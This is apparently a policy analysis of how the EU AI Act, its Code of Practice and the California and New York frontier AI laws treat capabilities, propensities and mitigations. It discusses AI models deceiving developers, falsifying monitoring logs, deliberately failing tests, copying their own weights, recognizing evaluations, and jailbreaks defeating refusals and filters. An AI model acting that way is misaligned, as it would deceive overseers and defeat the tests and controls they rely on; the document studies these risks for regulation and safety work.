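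Both definitions include a capability and are measurable, so both seem to fit the wording of Measure 4.1. But Company B's model stays below the tier only because of its behavior. Signatories decide how to use their tiers, so Company A could also rely on behavior at a later step, by arguing that the risk at this tier is acceptable partly because the model never copies itself unprompted.

Each company would still have to justify its criteria, add a safety margin for errors in its tests, and measure the ability. The AI Office could see the 80% in the Model Report. Good behavior can therefore be the deciding reason for accepting a risk of loss of control, but a signatory must still assess what the model can do.

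The rule is looser for risks outside the four that every signatory must consider. If capability tiers don't suit such a risk, a signatory may use other criteria. For discriminatory bias, for example, a company might require that a model's recommendations differ by less than one percentage point between groups of equally qualified applicants. That criterion measures only behavior, and meeting it could be enough.

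A model's tendency to behave well is weaker evidence of safety when the risk is misuse, because the user is trying to overcome that tendency. The Code lists a model's vulnerability to having its guardrails removed as a separate source of risk, and it treats refusal training as a mitigation that must withstand attack.

### Evading control and deceiving the developer in the state laws

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) use almost the same words about model behavior. Neither law has a term for tendencies, but both cover behavior in three provisions about things a model might do.

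The acts listed in the definition of catastrophic risk include evading the control of the developer or user. But a model that ignores an instruction to stop creates such a risk only if the incident could cause harm on the scale the definition requires.

A large frontier developer's framework must also describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This matters because developers may use a model widely for research and programming before they release it. A developer could argue that its model cannot get around oversight, that it tends not to, or that monitoring would catch it doing so.

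The third provision makes it a critical safety incident when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same incident in its account of the amended New York law. The invented cases below assume that the behavior demonstrates the increased risk.

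| Event | Is it reportable as deception? |
|---|---|
| The model lies in a scenario that testers built to tempt it into lying | No, the evaluation was designed to elicit deception |
| The model deliberately fails a biology test, and its developer underrates it | Probably, because the test was designed to measure biology |
| During internal programming work, the model falsifies the log that its developer uses to monitor it | Yes |
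| The model lies to a customer about a refund | No, it did not deceive its developer |

The exception for evaluations is sensible, because without it developers would have a reason not to look for deception. But it also means they do not have to file an incident report with the state when they find the clearest laboratory evidence of a tendency to deceive. An autonomous break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would not meet this definition unless the model had also deceived its own developer.

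Deception is the only type of critical safety incident in the California and New York laws that requires no actual harm. Loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. In New York, they have 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents, although its framework has to explain how it identifies them.

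Neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to test what a model tends to do. California's framework provisions, as reproduced by Public.Law, call for capability thresholds but not behavioral ones, and the same is true of New York's. A developer must carry out any behavioral tests it promises in its framework, but it does not have to promise any.

### How well developers can measure tendencies

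Tendencies are harder to score than abilities because more of a tendency is not always better. An assistant takes dangerous risks if it has too little caution and refuses ordinary work if it has too much. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test question a range of acceptable levels between −3 and +3. If nothing else affects the answer, a model should succeed when its level is within that range and fail otherwise.

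Their battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. One language model wrote the questions, each with an intended range, and a second model judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This comparison checks the quality of the questions and does not estimate any AI system's propensities. Some of the 28 resemble items on the Code's list, but none is called "lawlessness" or "collusion".

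Public benchmarks covered the Code's list very unevenly in 2025. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the Code's capabilities and propensities. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability, which left about 7% for everything else. Even the hallucination figure overstates how much the benchmarks test tendencies, because more than half of all the questions came from MMLU, a general knowledge exam on which a wrong answer may only show that the model lacks the knowledge. Developers also run private tests, which the study did not cover.

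### What 10,000 clean trials support

Suppose that a developer gives a model 10,000 office tasks, each with an opportunity to deceive its overseers, and it never does. If the trials are independent and the true rate of deception per task is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

By the statistical rule of three, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, for tasks like those in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this rule to argue that a clean result is informative about common failures but much less informative about rare ones.

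A model that deceives once in 1,000 tasks would almost certainly have failed at least one trial. Kaur calculates that a model that deceives once in 10,000 tasks has a 36.8% chance of passing every trial, and one that deceives once in 100,000 tasks has a 90.5% chance. If customers gave each of these two models 10 million similar tasks, the one that deceives once in 10,000 tasks would deceive someone about 1,000 times, and the other about 100 times.

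The result is also weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests. Someone who thought rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 equally likely should still give the higher rate a 38% chance after 10,000 clean trials. Kaur calculates that a developer would need 92,097 clean trials to shift the odds between those two rates by a factor of 100.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. They may not be if, for example, testers wrote 400 scenarios and ran 25 variations of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The 10,000 trials then count as about 2,900 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. Kaur describes this use of the correction as an approximation.

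### When the model may recognize the test

The larger problem is that a model may be able to tell a test from real work. If it always behaves well when it recognizes a test, evaluators learn nothing from those trials about how it behaves at other times.

| Share of trials recognized | Informative trials | 95% upper limit on deception when the model sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% |
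| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The developer sees 10,000 clean trials in every row. It may not know which row applies, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. More trials of the same kind help little if the model recognizes nearly all of them, and not at all if it recognizes every one.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally defines a model as "evaluation-aware" if its behavior depends on a signal correlated with being tested. The signal may simply be the format of the questions, and the model need not be planning to deceive. If a model may be evaluation-aware, good behavior in a finite test cannot show whether it behaves well everywhere or only when the signal is present.

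Santos-Grueiro showed that such a model can exist by applying ordinary fine-tuning to Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when prompts explicitly signaled an evaluation but behaved differently when they only implied one. The experiment does not estimate how often commercial models behave this way.

The proof also depends on a signal that lets the model tell trials from real work. If testers could remove that signal, this particular obstacle would disappear. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioral tests can find specific failures and measure compliance under the conditions tested, but argues that showing more than that would require evidence beyond a model's inputs and outputs, such as its internal workings.

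Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires model evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. A signatory may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is. The developer in the example might have to disclose that every trial involved a fictional company and lasted less than an hour. If the model deceives people only on tasks that take several days, the 10,000 trials give no upper bound on how often it does so in real use.

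Kaur makes the same point mathematically, showing that a clean test result supports no conclusion about deployment without an assumption that links the tested situations to the real ones. Kaur also compared two common collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts but 0.057 between them and the real queries. This gap matters a great deal for claims about what a model does unprompted, because much of that behavior would occur during ordinary work. It matters less for tests of how a model responds to attackers, who don't write like ordinary users.

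To meet the external validity requirement, signatories must therefore also explain why the trials are a fair guide to real use, and running 10,000 of them does not explain this. The Code sets no maximum for how often a model may recognize its tests, and signatories can document a difference between tests and real use without removing it. But they must also minimize the risk that a model deceives them during evaluations, and the Code lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. A signatory that relies on good behavior in tests therefore has reason to measure that ability. If outside researchers later showed that the model could recognize the 10,000 trials, the signatory might have to update its Model Report, because the Code lists a material loss of external validity as a ground for an update.

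Neither state law has an equivalent requirement. A large frontier developer could summarize the 10,000 trials in its transparency report without saying whether the model recognized them. But if the developer knew that the model had recognized most of them, it would risk violating the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

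## Mitigations: what stops a capable model from causing harm

A developer can admit that its model is able to do something dangerous and might do it if asked, but still call the risk acceptable because other measures prevent the harm. The Code gives examples of such measures and requires signatories to test how well they work. The state laws mainly require large developers to describe their measures.

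### Safety and security in the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides technical protections into two groups. Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) reduce the risk from the model itself, for example by filtering its answers. Security mitigations (Commitment 6) protect the model's weights and the computers that hold them, to prevent theft or unauthorized release of the model. The glossary adds governance mitigations, such as writing a framework and reporting incidents.

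A claim that mitigations stop a capable model from causing harm usually depends on both safety and security. In the thousand-request example, the published figure of 0.4% would no longer hold if someone stole the weights.

Each signatory sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its security must withstand. The goal must cover insiders, as well as criminals and other non-state groups. The glossary compares these groups to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Foreign intelligence services fall under "other expected threat actors", so the goal must cover them only if the signatory expects them to attack.

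The Code treats AI models as possible insider threats because a model might copy its own weights to an outside computer. Appendix 4 therefore lists sandboxes, which isolate a running model from other systems, alongside staff background checks and encryption of stored weights. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

### The exemption from security

Commitment 6 stops applying once a developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

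Open-weight models are close enough behind the best closed models for this exemption to matter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

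If the same gap held for every ability, a closed model that led the field in January could lose its required protection soon after July. But both measurements cover only hacking, and the Code does not state whether a model must be inferior in every capability or only overall. Attackers would still gain something by stealing a closed model that is worse at hacking than the best open-weight model but contains more knowledge about pathogens. The Code's recitals call for interpreting it in light of its purpose, which favors comparing the models one dangerous capability at a time.

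The exemption does not depend on a model's propensities. That makes sense when the risk is theft, but less sense when the risk is that the model escapes. A fairly weak model with a strong tendency to copy itself would be exempt from the sandboxes in Appendix 4, although its developer would still have to address the risk under Commitment 5.

### Eight examples of safety mitigations

Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, none of them mandatory. They act on very different things, which affects whether they still work when someone runs a stolen or published copy of the weights.

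| Example in Measure 5.1 | What it acts on | Effect on a copy running elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | What the model learns | Largely remains |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Traffic between users and the model | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds a filter |
| Changing behavior, such as by training the model to refuse | The model's tendencies | Remains until someone retrains the model |
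| Staging access, such as by admitting only vetted users | Who can use the model | Gone |
| Offering tools that help others reduce the risk | Defenses outside the company | Remains |
| Techniques that give strong numerical guarantees about behavior | Confidence in what the model will do | Depends on the technique |
| Techniques for safe dealings between AI agents, such as model identification | Interaction between agents | Depends on who runs the copy |
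| Emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning visible | The developer's oversight of the model | Depends on the method |

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, follows these differences more closely by sorting mitigations by how they work. It classes data filtering as "capability limitation", refusal training as "behavioral alignment", input and output filters as detection and intervention, and vetting as access control. A fifth group covers help for outside defenders, such as better screening of DNA orders.

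### How strong a safeguard must be

Under Measure 5.1, safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer releases the model. The Code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. It doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the AI Office to supplement the Code with guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. Such guidance could include a number.

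Safeguards vary widely in strength. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on two models held, while those on the other two were broken for less than $300 per model.

Under Appendix 3.3, the more a signatory relies on a mitigation to conclude that a risk is acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test that mitigation, including under attack. For the capable model in the example, the safeguards stop 796 of the 800 useful answers, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on them. The weak model has no safeguards to test. To apply this rule, a signatory must first work out what its own conclusion depends on.

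The tests must cover whether the mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A filter that stops every known jailbreak on release day may do much worse six months later. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately, to find the weak component, and together, since parts that work alone can fail in combination. For example, the refusals and the filter might each pass a separate test, but a single jailbreak might defeat both.

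Under Measure 4.1, signatories must then add a safety margin that allows for people circumventing, deactivating or subverting the mitigations. Suppose the developer in the example will accept the risk if its product gives no more than 20 useful answers per 1,000 dangerous requests, and it measured 4. But the filter's 95% success rate comes from only 80 answers, of which it stopped 76, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

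| What the margin allows for | Useful answers per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the test results are exactly right | 4 |
| The filter stops only 88% | 10 |
| A jailbreak defeats the refusals | 40 |
| A jailbreak defeats the refusals and the filter stops only 88% | 96 |

The product passes if the margin covers only sampling error, but fails if it also covers a jailbreak. The Code lets the signatory choose any margin that is appropriate for the risk, but a margin that doesn't account for jailbreaks would be hard to defend for a model that the public can use. If the refusals fail, the filter would have to block at least 97.5% of useful answers to keep the product within the limit.

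These duties continue after release. A signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that mitigations have weakened enough to materially undermine the framework. Its report on a serious incident must include any failure or circumvention of mitigations that contributed to the incident.

### Refusal training

The third example of a mitigation in Measure 5.1 is refusal training, although it changes the model's behavior. A small amount of further training can undo it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. AISI reports that DeepSeek's open-weight model V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the refusals hardly impeded the testers.

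Classifying refusal training as a mitigation is useful because the training must then withstand people who are trying to defeat it, and Appendix 3.3 requires tests under those conditions. If the Code treated refusals only as a propensity, a signatory might report only how often the model refuses ordinary users who ask for something dangerous.

A careless developer could count the effect of refusal training twice. It might test the trained model, find 80 useful answers and report a low propensity to help with weapons. It might then list refusal training as a mitigation that cuts the risk by 90% and arrive at 8, even though the 80 already reflected that training. To avoid this, the developer has to apply the 90% cut to the 800 useful answers the model gives without refusal training.

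The Code separately lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk. This differs from how often a model refuses, because two models with equal refusal rates can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can remove the refusals. The entry appears in Appendix 1.3.3, which covers affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools, the number of users, the level of human oversight, the release strategy, and the balance between attackers and defenders. A change in any of these can raise the risk even if the model's abilities and tendencies stay the same.

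### Filtered training data

Data filtering can change a model's tendencies or its abilities, depending on what the developer removes. The Code gives an example that concerns tendencies, which is removing data that could teach a model to write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. But the wording also covers removing papers on dangerous pathogens, which limits what the model knows.

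Filtering of that second kind is among the most durable defenses available, because a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training.

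These sources differ on how removing training data affects a model's other abilities. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an effect on beneficial capabilities. Both may be right, because a model trained without pathogen research could write software as well as one trained with it and still be worse at vaccine development, which draws on the same knowledge.

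Filtering also has gaps. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document or that it finds with a search tool. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the model may also infer some of the removed information from the harmless material left in its training data.

A developer can switch off refusals or an output filter for a test, but it can't switch off data filtering. Even the version with the fewest safeguards lacks the knowledge that was filtered out, and this affects the model's risk tier. The developer with tiers at 100, 500 and 950 useful answers counts those answers without safeguards. If filtering had reduced its model's score from 800 to 300, the model would be in the first tier. If refusal training had produced the same reduction, testers would remove the refusals, count 800 and put the model in the second tier.

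Measure 5.1 lists data filtering and refusal training side by side, but of the two, only filtering can support a capability claim. Thorough testing must still confirm that claim. If products built on the filtered model would include a search tool, and the model gave 550 useful answers when tested with one, it would return to the second tier.

### Vetted access

Of the four hard cases, limiting a model to approved users is the most clearly a mitigation, because it does not change the model itself. Approved users may even receive a more dangerous version. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer might give verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens.

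Suppose the developer in the example gives 2,000 approved biologists a version with neither refusals nor a filter. Each of them can get 800 useful answers, compared with 4 for a user of the public version. If one in 1,000 intends harm, that makes two people with harmful intent and access to the model's full abilities. The case for calling the risk acceptable then depends on the vetting and on any monitoring of approved users.

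The Code's testing rules don't fit vetting well. Appendix 3.3 requires "model evaluations" to assess how well mitigations work, but questioning a model can't show whether the company's staff would notice a forged letter from a university. The Code's evaluation methods do include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, so a signatory that relies heavily on vetting could have testers apply for access under false identities.

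### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights increases risk. The Code lists release strategy as a possible source of risk, and initially withholding the weights as an example of staged access. The Code's usual remedies for an unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling the model, but neither would retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

Commitment 5 still applies to open-weight models, but it is harder to meet for them because Measure 5.1 refers to the release strategy. A developer planning to publish the capable model would have to justify the release given 800 useful answers rather than 4. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described technical mitigations for open-weight models as immature overall.

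The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a capability claim that also covers versions other people might make. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, gives an example of evidence for such a claim. The company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other models. The modified model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's High threshold for biological risk. The comparison doesn't depend on any safeguard staying in place, but it does assume that OpenAI trained the model about as well as an attacker could.

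Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. The Code has no separate tiers for open-weight models. A signatory could reach a similar result by using a larger safety margin, or by setting lower tiers for models it plans to publish.

Releasing a model in stages can reveal flaws and give defenders time to prepare, but the developer has no control over the model once its weights are published. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

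### Whether the classification is coherent

The Code's treatment of these cases is coherent as a guide to managing risk, because capabilities and propensities are properties of a model, while mitigations are actions a developer takes. Refusal training can therefore be a mitigation, the resulting tendency to refuse can be a propensity, and the ease of removing that tendency can be a source of risk.

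The term "mitigation" works less well for distinguishing the reasons behind a conclusion, because it covers output filters, refusals and missing knowledge alike. A regulator who reads that a developer has applied safety mitigations can't tell how much protection would remain if the model were stolen. The Forum's categories would make that clear, and its member developers already know them.

Signatories must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which helps separate a filter's effect from the model's abilities. But this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of data filtering, because the filtering already affects both versions. A developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data to measure that effect, which would be very expensive and would produce a more dangerous model.

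### Mitigations in the state laws

California and New York require a large frontier developer's framework to address how the developer applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before deployment or extensive internal use, uses third parties to assess their effectiveness, and secures unreleased model weights. The California text reproduced by Public.Law and the New York State Senate's text are nearly identical, except that New York requires the framework to address these matters in detail.

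None of these clauses sets a minimum strength for mitigations. A hypothetical framework might read: "If a model crosses our biology threshold, we train it to refuse dangerous requests and filter its answers. A committee reviews both measures before release, and an outside firm tests them each year." That covers three of the four matters. New York would probably require more detail, but neither state's wording would stop the company from using a filter that catches 5% of dangerous answers instead of 95%. In the earlier example, 76 useful answers would reach users instead of 4, and the company's own committee would decide whether that was adequate.

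The provision on third parties is also weak, because a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested its safeguards. A framework only has to describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report only has to summarize how far they were involved. The Code, by contrast, normally requires qualified outside evaluators to take part in the evaluations, including tests of mitigations.

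New York's act doesn't define "mitigation". Refusal training, vetting and output filters would fit the ordinary meaning of the word. Filtering training data fits less easily, because the framework covers mitigations that a developer applies "based on the results" of its capability assessments, and the developer has to filter the data before there is a finished model to assess. The developer could point to the results for an earlier model, though.

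Like Commitment 6, the security clause covers only unreleased weights. It doesn't exempt models that are weaker than an open-weight rival, but it doesn't specify which attackers the security must withstand.

New York treats other AI models differently from the Code in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that its model repeats what is in a library book, but it can't use the exclusion to argue that filtering is pointless because an open-weight model gives the same answers.

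The act's original text required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, but the 2026 amendment dropped that duty. DIGIT, the state's new AI office, could restore part of it, because the amended act lets it adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. Such rules could require developers to disclose how their safeguards performed under attack. It is doubtful that the office could also set a minimum level of performance, because the act contains no such standard for a rule to implement.

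## Must a developer say what its risk conclusion rests on?

None of the four texts requires a developer to state whether its risk conclusion depends on capability, behavior or mitigations. The Code comes closest, because signatories must give the AI Office enough information to work this out. The AI Act by itself requires evidence but no written argument. In California and New York, a large developer can write the required summaries without revealing the reason for its conclusion.

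### Evidence without an argument in the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess that risk, which almost inevitably means reaching a conclusion about it. But the article doesn't require the provider to write that conclusion down or give reasons for it.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. For a model with systemic risk, they include the evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also explain how the system's software components "build or feed into each other",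 which would cover a filter between the model and the user.

A thorough file on the capable model in the thousand-request example would list 800 useful answers without safeguards, 80 after refusal training and 4 after the filter. An official could infer from these figures why the provider considers the model safe. But Annex XI doesn't specify which versions to test, so another provider might test only the finished product and record only the 4 useful answers. The official could object that Article 55 requires evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art, but until the provider ran more tests, its file would show the same result for the capable model and the weak one.

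A provider that does not follow the Code may still have to explain its risk conclusion. Unless it complies with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request), it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A provider probably cannot show that it has mitigated a risk adequately without explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable, though it can choose the form of that explanation.

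The Commission could also make the duty to give reasons explicit by amending Annex XI. Article 53 lets it do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, "in light of evolving technological developments". It is debatable whether adding this duty would count as a response to such developments.

### What the Code's Model Report reveals

Unlike the Act, Measure 7.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the Model Report to contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including the safety margins. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. Measure 7.3 also requires a comparison between the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model fully elicited.

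The Code compares risks, not counts of answers, but the counts from the example can stand in for them.

| Content of the Model Report | Capable model with safeguards | Weak model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Result with mitigations in place | 4 | 4 (there are none) |
| Result with the model fully elicited | 800 | 4 |
| Conditions under which the justification fails | The filter breaks, a jailbreak works, or someone steals the weights | Testers missed an ability, or someone adds better tools or expert training data |
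| Safety mitigations and their limitations | Refusal training and a filter | None |

Neither developer has to label its conclusion "capability" or "mitigation". An official can still see from the middle column that the capable model is acceptable only because safeguards stop 796 useful answers.

The comparison is less informative about how much each safeguard contributes. A second capable model might have much better refusal training, which lets only 5 useful answers through, and a poor filter that stops one of them. Its developer would also report 800 and 4. If both filters failed, the first product would give 80 useful answers and the second would give 5, because the first developer relies heavily on its filter and the second relies almost entirely on its model's behavior.

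Other parts of the report help to separate these cases. Signatories must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and compare scores across model versions and test settings. They must also describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. If the first developer tested the refusing model without its filter, it would have to report the 80. The Code's rules on testing mitigations make such a test likely, since the conclusion depends so much on the filter.

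The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps officials distinguish refusal from inability. In the example, refusal training accounts for at least 720 of the 1,000 responses, so five random samples would include at least one refusal about 99.8% of the time. An official would then know that a low score came partly from the model declining to answer. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough.

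For loss of control, the list of failure conditions may be more useful than the comparison. One example is the model that copies itself to another computer in 80% of attempts when told to, but never tries in 10,000 ordinary tasks. Full elicitation would reveal the 80% rate. The low risk in normal use could then be due to the model's good behavior, a sandbox that contains it, or both. A developer that relies on the model's behavior should write that its justification fails if the model starts copying itself unprompted or turns out to have recognized the tests. One that relies on the sandbox should write that its justification fails if the model finds a way out.

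A developer could try to avoid this by listing only a vague condition, such as "a material change in the model's risk profile". That would technically be a condition, but it would be hard to reconcile with a detailed justification, and the AI Office could demand more information.

### When the justification stops being true

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include a condition on its own list coming true, serious incidents or near misses (including ones involving a similar model from another company), and changes in how people use the model. Leaving a condition off the list doesn't remove the duty to update, because the list supplies only one of the grounds.

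Suppose three months after release, someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the refusals and the filter. The developer of the capable model must reassess the risk and update its report within a reasonable time, then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The developer of the weak model has no safeguards for the jailbreak to defeat, so its justification would probably still hold. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a report update, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market.

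A signatory must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt if its capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the existing model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The Code gives the written reasons some priority. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. But it must provide, without delay, an interim report that includes the justification and the failure conditions. The comparison with the fully elicited model can come later. For about three weeks, the Office might therefore have an argument for the capable model's safety without the 800 figure, unless the company includes that figure in the argument. Small and medium-sized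 companies may also give less detail in their reports.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer that uses the "similarly safe or safer" route in Appendix 2 of the Code is in effect arguing that a new model is acceptable because an earlier one, the reference model, was. That argument therefore depends on what made the reference model acceptable.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must know the reference model's characteristics well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must meet the conditions on benchmark scores and known differences, and must not create a materially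 different risk scenario.

If the capable model from the example is the reference, a successor with 795 useful answers before safeguards, the same refusal training and the same filter could qualify. A model with 300 useful answers before safeguards and the same refusal training but no filter probably could not. It is less capable, but 30 useful answers would reach users instead of 4, and the missing filter is a known difference that raises the risk.

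A developer whose model qualifies need not obtain outside evaluations, publish a summary, or give independent evaluators access after release. It must still justify the risk and compare it with and without mitigations. It must also explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria. However, signatories need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so the successor's report may rely heavily on the reference model's report.

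If that earlier report exists, the AI Office can look up the figures 800 and 4 in it. A reference model from before July 2025 may not have a report, since the Act gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. In that case, the successor's report would have to set out the reasons in full. Otherwise, it would compare the new model to one whose safety nobody had justified to the Office in writing.

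Small differences can also add up, because the Code disregards minor gains in ability. If ten models in a row each gave 1% more useful answers than the one before, and each served as the reference for the next, the number of useful answers would rise from 800 to about 884. Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly require a comparison with the first model. The company's risk tiers limit this, because a model that reached the tier at 950 would need that tier's safeguards however small the last gain was.

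If a reference model loses its status, for example because a serious flaw is found, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. The general duty to update a Model Report could require the developer to act sooner if the same flaw undermined the newer model's justification.

### What the public sees under the Code

Readers outside the AI Office may learn far less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only when one is necessary, and the Code doesn't name anyone other than the signatory to decide when that is. The summary must contain high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. Signatories remove anything that would weaken those mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information.

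The list of required contents does not include the justification, the failure conditions or the comparison with the fully elicited model. A summary for the capable model might read: "We found the biological risk acceptable. Our mitigations include refusal training and an output filter." The developer of the weak model could add the same safeguards as a precaution and publish the same two sentences. Readers could not tell from these summaries that only the capable model needs the safeguards to keep its risk acceptable.

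The AI Office, by contrast, must receive the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. Some of this difference is justified, because details of the answers that get past a filter would help attackers, and a thief could learn from the figure of 800 that the weights are worth stealing. Those reasons apply less strongly to a sentence saying that the conclusion depends on safeguards.

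### Summaries in California and New York

In both California and New York, a large frontier developer's public transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took to fulfill its framework. The California text on Public.Law and the amended New York text from the New York State Senate list the same four items.

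A hypothetical developer of the capable model might write:

"We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework and concluded that the risk is low. An outside firm took part in the biological tests. We applied and reviewed the mitigations our framework requires."

This addresses all four items in some form. It mentions mitigations but doesn't show whether the risk would be low without them. A regulator might object that four sentences give too little detail to count as summaries, although neither statute sets a minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

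The same analysis quotes a recommendation that went further than SB 53. It came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group called for transparency about risks, mitigations and "how the two interrelate". It also favored transparency about safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A developer that explained how risks and mitigations interrelate would reveal whether its risk conclusion depended on a filter. SB 53 requires developers to report on both subjects but not to explain how they interrelate.

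The committee nevertheless described the transparency report as including "mitigation steps, and evaluations of their effectiveness" as outlined in the developer's framework. It was probably relying on the fourth item, which covers steps taken to fulfill the framework. On that reading, a developer whose framework promises to test its filter would have to summarize how the test went, and the 95% figure might become public. A developer whose framework doesn't promise this would have less to summarize.

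California's "approaches" could require less of a framework than New York's "describes in detail" and "handles". In California, it might be enough for a developer to write, "We consult experts and consider whether a model could substantially help an attacker." In New York, the developer would probably also have to explain which tests it runs, what result crosses the threshold, who decides, and what happens next.

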